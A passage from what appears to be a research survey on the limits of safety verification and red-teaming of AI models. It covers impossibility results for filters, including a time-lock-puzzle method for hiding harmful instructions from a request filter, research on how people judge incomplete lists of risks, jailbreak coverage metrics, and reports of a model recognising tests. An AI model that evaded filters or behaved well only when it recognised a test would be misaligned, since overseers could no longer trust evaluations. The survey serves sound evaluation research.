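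Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a mathematical counterpart to Herley's argument. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. It will never open the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody had proved the conjecture when he wrote in November 2026. Seeing the safe open would show that the program is harmful, but no amount of watching can show that it is harmless.

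Proving Goldbach's conjecture wouldn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a checker certifies only programs that will never open the safe. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and opens the safe if the checker certifies it. Certifying this program would be a mistake, so the checker never does, and the program never opens the safe. Every reliable checker misses some harmless programs in this way.

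A related theorem rules out a single procedure for checking every possible system, but people can still prove something about one particular system, as the seL4 team did. Developers can also restrict themselves to systems they can check. The Linux operating system has a checker that accepts an extension only if it can prove the extension safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) therefore draws too much from the theorem when it argues that nobody can decide any non-trivial question about the alignment of a sufficiently general AI.

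The theorems don't imply that filters often fail either. Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum for a filter's average error. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, though there may be no practical way to find it. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were harmful. Among the longest programs, a test of only the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the harmful ones. A test of 128 steps missed none of the harmful programs he could identify, whatever their length. He concludes that the problem is mainly programs designed to defeat the checker.

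Preventing an action is also easier than predicting it. A guard who stops anyone from opening the safe doesn't need to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions if it sees every action in advance and can stop any of them. The firm's payment program is a monitor of this kind.

### Filters that judge language

Many AI companies rely on filters that try to recognise harmful requests or answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no fast filter on requests can work, given standard assumptions in cryptography. They use a time-lock puzzle, a coded message that is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computing to open. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in the puzzle and hides the puzzle in the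 wording of an innocent-looking request. The model does enough computing to open the puzzle, then obeys the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle or tell the request from an ordinary one.

The proof shows that such models could exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that had once seemed only theoretical. One case doesn't show how often this happens. Their conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model doesn't apply to the payment cap, which works without judging whether a request is innocent.

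*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) provides more direct evidence about real filters by applying formal verification to filters built on three language models. It defines harmful regions in the numbers a model uses to represent text, then checks whether the filter catches every point in each region. Every filter tested provably missed some points. However, a missed point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so the result rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how easily an attacker could get past the filters.

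No method described here provides a comparable guarantee about what an agent's words will lead people to do. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their proof, and Amer and colleagues show that monitoring gives no advantage when the harm lies in delivering a text, because the monitor must then judge the text before anyone reads it. The firm's agent could stay within the payment cap and still write a misleading summary that persuades the financial controller to pay a fraudster by hand. The firm could allow the agent to send only fixed forms with the supplier's name and the amount, but then it would lose most of the benefit of an agent that can write. If it wants free-form summaries, it has to rely on tests and the controller's judgement.

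## Experiments on how people judge incomplete lists of failures

How risky a system seems depends partly on which failures somebody has listed. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s and found that people neglect failures missing from a list, but also that naming more possibilities can raise their estimates of the risk without adding any evidence.

### A car that won't start

The classic experiment used a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Engineers draw fault trees for complicated systems such as nuclear power stations. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein chose a simpler failure, a car that won't start. They also describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

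The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Most of these branches listed specific causes, such as leaving the lights on. A seventh branch was "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays belonged to each branch.

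Some students saw the full tree, and others saw one of two pruned trees, each missing three branches. In the instructions, the psychologists warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. A student who allowed properly for the missing branches would have added those branches' whole share to "all other problems". The psychologists worked out that share from the answers of people who saw the full tree. They repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

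| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share needed for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of the delays to branches that the first pruned tree left out. Students who saw that pruned tree attributed only about 6 of those 39 percentage points to "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, was 43%, up from 26% with the full tree.

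Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while the students moved about 16%. There were only 29 mechanics in all, so some of the difference may be chance. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust completely.

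A second study by Fischhoff and his co-authors bears more directly on arguments about AI. People who saw a pruned tree judged a car less likely to fail to start, from any cause, than people who saw the full tree did. So a short list can make the total risk look smaller, as well as the unnamed part. Someone who has heard of three routes to an AI catastrophe, and finds all three far-fetched, will probably assign too little probability to the rest, even after a warning that there are others.

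But nobody in these experiments measured how often each problem actually keeps cars from starting. The figure of 46.8% would have made the two groups of students agree, but the full tree may have been the misleading one. Slovic and colleagues report that people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Adding detail within a branch made little difference. An analyst therefore can't find the right estimate by splitting branches until the total looks big enough.

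### Why people neglect the missing branches

At least three things could explain why people give too little to "all other problems". They may judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call *availability*, and a cause that isn't on the page comes to mind less easily. The branches may be ambiguous, so people put a missing cause under a branch that is still there. Or people may trust the tree and assume its designer would have included anything important.

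In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations. They varied a cover story to make the tree more or less credible. Separately, they observed which causes people came up with and how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity that designers couldn't remove added to it. Credibility explained none of the effect.

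The result for credibility suggests that participants underestimated "other" because they didn't think of enough things that belonged in it, rather than because they trusted the designer. Such trust would have been reasonable, since if a good mechanic leaves the ignition off a list, that is some evidence that ignition trouble is rare. If participants simply didn't think of enough missing items, telling a committee that its list of AI risks is incomplete may do little good. Asking the members to think of some missing routes before they give a number might do more, though they could then overestimate those routes.

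### How naming the parts raises an estimate

That danger is the subject of *support theory*, which Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed to explain why different descriptions of the same event lead to different probabilities. In their account, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is

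support for H ÷ (support for H + support for A).

*Unpacking* a hypothesis means replacing a general description with a list of its parts. According to the theory, unpacking a hypothesis can increase its support but never reduces it. Suppose a manager's support for "someone will defraud the firm" is 2 and her support for "nobody will" is 8, so she puts the chance of fraud at 20%. A consultant then asks her about "fraud by false invoice, stolen password, malicious calendar invitation or any other method". If this raises her support for fraud to 4, her estimate becomes 4/12, or 33%, although the question covers the same events. If the consultant also unpacks "nobody will" by listing ways the bank or the staff might stop a fraud, her estimate may fall again.

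Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found such effects among doctors. They described a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw the same list with appendicitis and two more diagnoses added. The first group gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The second group gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

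The doctors with the longer list may have been more accurate. Appendicitis is a real possibility in such a patient, and a doctor who had forgotten it would benefit from the reminder. A list of routes to harm can help in the same way if it names one that the reader had overlooked but would take seriously.

A reminder can't explain another of their experiments. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians and asked each of them for the probability of one outcome:

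- dying in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living for more than one year but less than ten: 55%
- living for more than ten years: 69%

Exactly one of these four outcomes will happen, so the averages should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Physicians already know that a patient might live for five years, yet they gave too much weight to whichever outcome the question named, relative to the ones it left unnamed. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

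This is a serious problem for anyone who estimates the total risk from AI by asking about each route separately and adding the answers. The total can be far too high even when each answer looks modest. Very small probabilities make the problem worse, because people may assign any event that seems possible a minimum probability that is too large. Suppose an expert considers 50 independent routes that each have a true chance of 0.1%, but she gives each one 1% because she is unwilling to go lower. The true chance that at least one occurs is about 4.9%, but her answers imply 39.5%.

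Unpacking can also help people who expect AI to go well. The four survival stories that Cappelen and colleagues describe unpack "humanity survives", so support theory predicts that readers will find destruction less likely after seeing them listed. Soares says that many things must go right. Each of them is also something that could go wrong, so listing them unpacks "humanity fails" and should have the opposite effect.

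Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache and said that many diagnoses were possible. When they gave only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when they described the same symptoms but also named four more serious conditions.

### When examples lower an estimate

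Later experiments found no such effect in some cases and the opposite effect in others. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 students in Britain and the United States descriptions such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely it was that Sarah hated "some types of pets". Others were asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions cover the same possibilities.

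Across all the descriptions, the average answer was 56.2% with no example and 57.3% with a typical one, such as tarantulas. The typical example could have raised the answer under support theory, but it made almost no difference. An atypical example, such as horses, lowered the answer to 44.6%, which is impossible under the theory. Students who memorised a list of words that included "horses", and then answered the question with no example in it, gave an average of 55.0%, so merely bringing the atypical example to mind wasn't enough to cause this drop.

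Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people interpret a category narrowly, as its typical members. On this view, mentioning a typical example adds nothing, and mentioning an atypical one makes the category seem a worse fit. They also point out that Tversky and Yuval Rottenstreich predicted that unpacking would increase judged probability in three problems, but observed an increase in only two. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues later reported the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, where typical examples had no effect and atypical ones lowered judged probability. Because Rottenstreich had worked on support theory with Tversky, this result is harder to dismiss as the work of the theory's opponents.

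Detail can reduce an estimate in a second way. It makes the description longer and harder to take in, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. In six studies, Redden and Frederick (*Unpacking Unpacking*, 2011) found that unpacking often made an event seem less likely, especially if people could already think of the details easily.

Support theory also implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%, which experiments have not always found. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students how likely the heart patient was to survive his stay in hospital and another how likely he was to die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which nearly match the prediction. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

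So a long list of AI dangers won't necessarily alarm people. If they see plausible routes to harm that they had overlooked, they will probably raise their estimates of the risk. But if the list opens with something that sounds like science fiction to them, they may lower their estimates for the whole category, including its ordinary routes. A critic who picks the strangest scenario and asks how likely "that sort of thing" is may get a low answer for the same reason.

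### Detailed stories

Any one item on a list of possible failures is enough for harm, but every event in a story must happen, so adding an event can only make the story less probable. People often think added events make it more probable. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people who read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be both than to be a bank teller.

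People also make this mistake when there is no vivid character. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, used sets of three spinners, each a circle with a black sector and an arrow. Participants estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. If each circle is half black, the chance is 12.5%. The answer should never be higher than the chance for the least likely spinner, since that arrow has to stop in the black along with the other two. Fewer than half of the participants consistently followed this rule, and as a group they greatly overestimated the joint probabilities. Even those who followed it tended to overestimate the smallest joint probabilities.

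Fischhoff also describes an earlier experiment by Slovic with two kinds of gamble. One paid out if a single event occurred, and the other only if four events, each more likely than that one, all occurred. Both gave the same overall chance of winning, just as a one-in-sixteen draw and four heads in a row do. People were much more willing to play the gamble that required four events. Fischhoff suggests several reasons for such mistakes, including that coherent stories are persuasive and that people fail to notice an unlikely step in an otherwise likely story.

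An investor who asks for a convincing, detailed account of how AI could destroy humanity could therefore be misled by the answer. Five plausible steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only a 33% chance of all happening. A story such as that of Sable can show that a route is coherent, but the details that make it vivid also make that exact sequence improbable. Reassuring stories have the same weakness. A plan in which monitors notice a misbehaving AI, staff believe the monitors, managers agree to act and the shutdown works also depends on every step succeeding, and readers will probably overestimate the chance of that.

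### Estimates of AI risk

None of these experiments asked about AI, but one survey of AI researchers contains a similar anomaly. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. AI Impacts asked others how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it.

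Naming a cause may have made the outcome seem more likely, as it did for the doctors. But different people answered the two questions, so the difference could also be due to chance. A proper test would randomly assign experts to one of three questions about the same catastrophe: one that names no routes to it, one that lists routes to it, and one that gives an equally long list of ways people might prevent it. If the answers differed by a factor of two, readers could not treat a figure such as the 10% that Tokson cites as independent of how the survey asked the question.

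## What red-team coverage and clean test results show

People who judge a risk from an incomplete list tend to neglect whatever is missing from it. Red-teaming depends less on judgement, because testers try to make a system do harm and see what happens. But testers also work from lists of harms to look for and kinds of attack to try, and those lists limit what their results can show.

### What coverage metrics count

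Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result. A tester who finds one trick and repeats it a thousand times may report a high rate but have learned about only one weakness. Researchers therefore also use *coverage metrics*, which measure how much of a defined space of attacks or harms a test has covered.

One such metric is the share of harm categories in which testers cause a failure. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, score each answer from 0 to 1 in each category, and count a category as triggered if its highest score passes a threshold:

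coverage = categories triggered ÷ categories listed.

Researchers listed six categories of weakness, including leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming, and ran an automated search for them in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The search found 47 weaknesses, with at least one in every category, so its coverage was 100%. Help with making weapons isn't one of the six categories, so this result doesn't show whether the model would provide it.

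The same idea works for kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, start from the six classes of prompt injection in their earlier work, now divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and calculate

technique coverage = entries with at least one successful attack ÷ entries in the taxonomy

at each level. Against one open model, their program succeeded in all six classes and with more than 90% of the techniques. None of the rival programs they ran covered more than 65%.

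Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, use a grid of 14 safety policies and 8 languages, which makes 112 cells. A cell counts as covered if the red-teaming program finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts in 10,000 tries:

coverage = cells covered ÷ 112.

They also measure diversity. Software sorts up to 1,000 successful prompts from each cell by topic, and they average the number of topics:

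diversity = (topics in cell 1 + … + topics in cell 112) ÷ 112.

A program that keeps returning to the same few topics can have full coverage and low diversity.

Each of these denominators comes from a list that somebody had to write. If researchers added a seventh class to the taxonomy and no attack in it worked, class coverage would fall from 100% to 86%, although neither the model nor the attacks had changed. The diversity metric depends a little less on such a list, because testers don't have to name the topics in advance. But it counts only topics within the 14 policies and 8 languages, and the total depends on how finely the software sorts the topics.

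These metrics count successful attacks, so a score of 100% means the testers broke the model in every way on the list. Hu and colleagues note that high coverage can mean either an effective red team or an unsafe model. By the same reasoning, low coverage can mean either a safe model or a poor red team.

Leaving a kind of attack off the list can only make a model look safer, because an attacker needs just one that works. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of test scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker concentrated on a single kind of attack. The general attacker had missed much of the model's weakness to that kind of attack. They also describe a test of two search strategies. The one with the higher attack success rate (45.5% against 40.0%) found 24 distinct weaknesses, while the other found 81.

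### How instructions and scoring change the results

The organisers of a red-team exercise decide what to ask for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took instructions that five organisations had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each organisation's instructions to name one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker then wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five models. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

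Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, and changing the model typically changed them by a factor of 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeeded to begin with, those factors would raise the share to about 20% and 21%. So the kind of harm requested mattered nearly as much as the model tested. Against the largest model, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they named one specific, severe harm, which the model was more likely to refuse.

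Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-team exercise can't certify the absence of harms its instructions didn't cover. This is sound, but the comparison of 1.24 with 1.31 is rough because it relies on only three kinds of harm and five models. Some of the 1.24 may also reflect real differences in how well models guard against each harm, which is what a red team is supposed to find. The attackers were also AI agents, and people might respond differently to the same instructions.

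Testers must also decide what counts as a success. For *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. One judge rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable and another Llama 3, while a human reader found little difference between them. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes, such as counting a refusal as harmful because it mentioned bombs, and some from different ideas of harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes similar problems in well-known studies of jailbreaks. Companies and outside researchers also disagree about what counts as success. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected a claimed jailbreak of its model Fable 5, partly because the answers contained only general information that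 was already public, according to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose that the red team finds nothing. Anthropic reported, for example, that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that red-teaming as people now practise it can prove that a weakness exists but can't give concrete assurances about safety or put a number on risk. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is more optimistic. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, argues that a clean result can be strong evidence about common failures and is almost worthless for rare ones, and that testers can calculate where one becomes the other. The argument has four steps:

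1. Choose two harm rates to compare, where a harm rate is the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer. Kaur usually compares a rate p with one half as large, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim.
2. Work out the chance that n independent prompts all pass. It is (1 − p)^n at the higher rate and (1 − p/2)^n at the lower one.
3. Divide the first chance by the second. This gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result, [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.
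4. Multiply the old odds of the higher rate by this ratio.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table applies the steps to a test of that size, for someone who initially believes there is a 10% chance that the higher rate is correct.

| Rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | The 10% chance becomes | Likelihood ratio of exactly one harmful answer |
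|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.8% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 0.77 | 7.9% | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 0.97 | 9.8% | 1.95 |

At a 1% harm rate, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, so it would be surprising to see none. At 0.01%, they would usually produce none, so a clean result is only weak evidence against that rate. A model that never fails is 186 times as likely to produce a clean result as one that fails 1% of the time, but only 1.05 times as likely as one that fails 0.01% of the time.

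Kaur also points out that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer, which with 520 prompts happens when the higher rate is above about 0.13%. This is easy to misread, because a single harmful answer does not always favour the higher rate. If the higher rate is above about 0.27%, one harmful answer in 520 also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would probably have produced more of them. At 1%, both results are reassuring, though the clean one is more so.

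Kaur also argues, as Herley does about security, that one reproducible failure proves a model can produce a harmful answer, but no number of clean results can prove that it can't. Whether the model can produce one at all may be the more important question for harms that are serious even if they happen only once.

### How large a test would have to be

Rearranging the formula gives the number of prompts a test needs. To divide the odds of the higher rate by a factor F, a clean test needs roughly

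n ≈ 2 × ln(F) ÷ p.

Dividing the odds by ten takes 458 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 46,049 for 0.01% and 460,514 for 0.001%.

How large F should be depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should approve the release only if the evidence lowers those odds by a factor of at least 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if "unsafe" means a 1% harm rate, and 92,097 if it means 0.01%.

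Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. If so, a clean result can't halve the odds of any harm rate below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, however varied the prompts are. For harm rates below this *feasibility boundary*, she recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger tests. Nobody knows which dangers are below it. Kaur says current evidence doesn't rule out that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is among them, but she doesn't claim that it is.

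The limit of 100,000 looks low now that software writes the prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes a test of four models with several hundred thousand prompts. A million independent prompts would move the boundary to about one in 720,000. At that rate, a model that answers a billion prompts a day would still produce about 1,400 harmful answers daily.

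Large tests also contain less information than their size suggests, because their prompts are seldom independent. Test writers often produce many variants of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this *clustering* with

effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how similarly a model treats prompts in the same family, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 and ρ is only 0.1, they are worth about 153 independent prompts. A clean result then divides the odds of a 1% harm rate by about two instead of fourteen. Kaur warns that using the corrected number in this way is only an approximation, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

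Failure rates can also be confusing because they may count either prompts or answers. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave an answer worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. It had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were bad. If one bad answer was enough to count a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 bad answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all answers. Users would want to know the rate per answer because they receive individual answers.

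### Test prompts and real ones

A clean result, like the Good-Turing estimate, applies only to prompts similar to those in the test, so extending it to real use requires a separate argument that real prompts are similar too.

Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. On two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real messages. This is unsurprising, because most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. A comparison with real attackers' messages would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. The results therefore don't show how closely the test prompts resemble what attackers write.

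Tests with a fixed set of attacks can also badly underestimate an adaptive adversary. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero. Most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Forkast reports that the research organisation Apollo found signs of this recognition in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. But a dangerous model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would be almost as likely as a safe one to produce a clean result.

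### Why a high success rate can be uninformative

Skilled red-teamers don't just run through a fixed list of prompts, so Kaur extends the calculation to any procedure. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure produces a harmful result if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the model is acceptably safe. If it produces none, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀).

An attack success rate measured on dangerous models estimates only q₁. Suppose an expert team breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break the firm's new email agent, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and a 10% chance of danger falls to 1.2%. A fixed test would need about 2,200 clean prompts to provide as much evidence against a harm rate of 0.1%. If a second team breaks 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, its failure has a likelihood ratio of two thirds,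 and the chance of danger falls only to 6.9%. Failure by a third team that breaks half of dangerous models and no safe ones would lower the chance to 5.3%. The third team's failure is therefore better evidence than the second's, despite its much lower success rate on dangerous models.

A recalculation confirms Kaur's figures with one exception. The caption of her table of such procedures describes two of them as differing by "two orders of magnitude" in the evidence they provide. The entries are 3.17 bits for one attempt by a team like the first and 2.92 bits for five attempts by a team like the second, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The difference per attempt is therefore about fivefold. The mistake doesn't affect her argument.

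To use the formula correctly, testers have to count a whole campaign as one attempt, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on earlier answers. A second attempt means starting again, preferably with a different person who knows nothing about the first. Counting the hundred messages as independent tests would make a clean result look much stronger than it is.

Testers also need to know q₁ and q₀. They can estimate q₁ by trying the procedure on a model they know is dangerous, though Kaur finds that almost no developers report such a trial. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model they know is acceptably safe. Unlisted routes add a difficulty that Kaur doesn't discuss. If researchers make the dangerous model by planting a flaw in it, they learn how often the red team finds flaws of a kind someone has already thought of. The team may be much less likely to find other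 kinds, in which case a clean result is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that records only passes and failures discards information, because a model that refused a request may have come close to answering it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that a test is too small to show. Language models choose their words partly at random, so each request has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if it produces a refusal nearly every time. The method has four steps:

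1. Estimate that probability for each request in the test.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Measure how fast the highest probability rises as the number of requests grows.
4. Extend the trend to the number of requests the model will receive in use.

In this trend, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, where Q(n) is the probability of harm from the worst request in n. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Using base-10 logs, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If the trend continues, the next two values are 2.67 and 1.78, so the worst of 10,000 requests should have about a 1 in 460 chance of producing harm, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly look clean, even though the trend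 implies that a much larger set would include a request that produces harm fairly often.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on older Claude models, with requests about making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their worst-case risk settings, 72% were that close. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is likely to succeed, because many small chances add up.

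*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to measure rare failures, importance sampling. The researchers make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the copy. The more the alteration raised an answer's probability, the less weight they give that answer. With 500 samples, they can estimate a chance of harm of around one in 10,000 for a particular request. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Kaur's boundary applies to tests that only count failures at their natural rate, so methods like these can provide information about rates below it.

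These methods still depend on lists, because testers have to choose the requests and name the harmful behaviour before they can measure how close a model came to it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that its estimates of extreme use of computing resources by twelve models vary substantially with the choice of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that requests in actual use will be like those in the test, and they didn't study attackers who adapt. Their forecasts therefore cover untried wordings that resemble those in the test, but not new kinds of attack or harm.

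### What rising effort reveals

Another way to summarise a red-team test is to report how much work the testers needed to get past the model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) times how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives times of 10 minutes for one leading system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. FAR.AI instead estimates how much an attacker using its software would have to spend. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works for more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a time of six hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a similar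 figure.

| Tester | Model | Harm | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Earlier of two systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| AISI | System released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 | Every field tested | $58 |
| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Weakest result | Under $300 |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Every field tested | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

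The effort needed to break models hasn't risen evenly across types of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reports that one model took 5 hours to break for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Greater capability alone doesn't make models much safer. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. AISI attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the work developers put into them. For instance, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6, according to its safety report, *GPT-5.6*.

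The time to the first success depends on the easiest route to harm that remains, so it can't show whether developers have closed most of the routes or left nearly as many that are harder to find. Suppose a model has three weaknesses, which an expert would find in ten minutes, seven hours and eight hours. Closing the first would raise the time to the first success 42-fold but leave two weaknesses. Closing the other two instead would leave only one, but the time wouldn't change. Something like closing the easiest weakness may have happened in AISI's comparison, where the experts broke the earlier system with a publicly known weakness but had to invent a new attack for the later one.

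Developers do close particular routes to harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes checking the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and running new automated searches. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real gain against the attacks in that set, but how far it extends to other attacks depends on whether the model learned something general.

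There is evidence that better red-team results don't always mean fewer routes to harm. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of three defences for AI agents. The defence that lowered the attack success rate most removed only 12.5% of the distinct weaknesses, and none of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked. In another study they cite, researchers trained a model to resist attacks that mostly followed two patterns, and its failure rate against an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. FAR.AI's figures assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expert attackers who learned from their results found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so the low-skill search had missed most of them.

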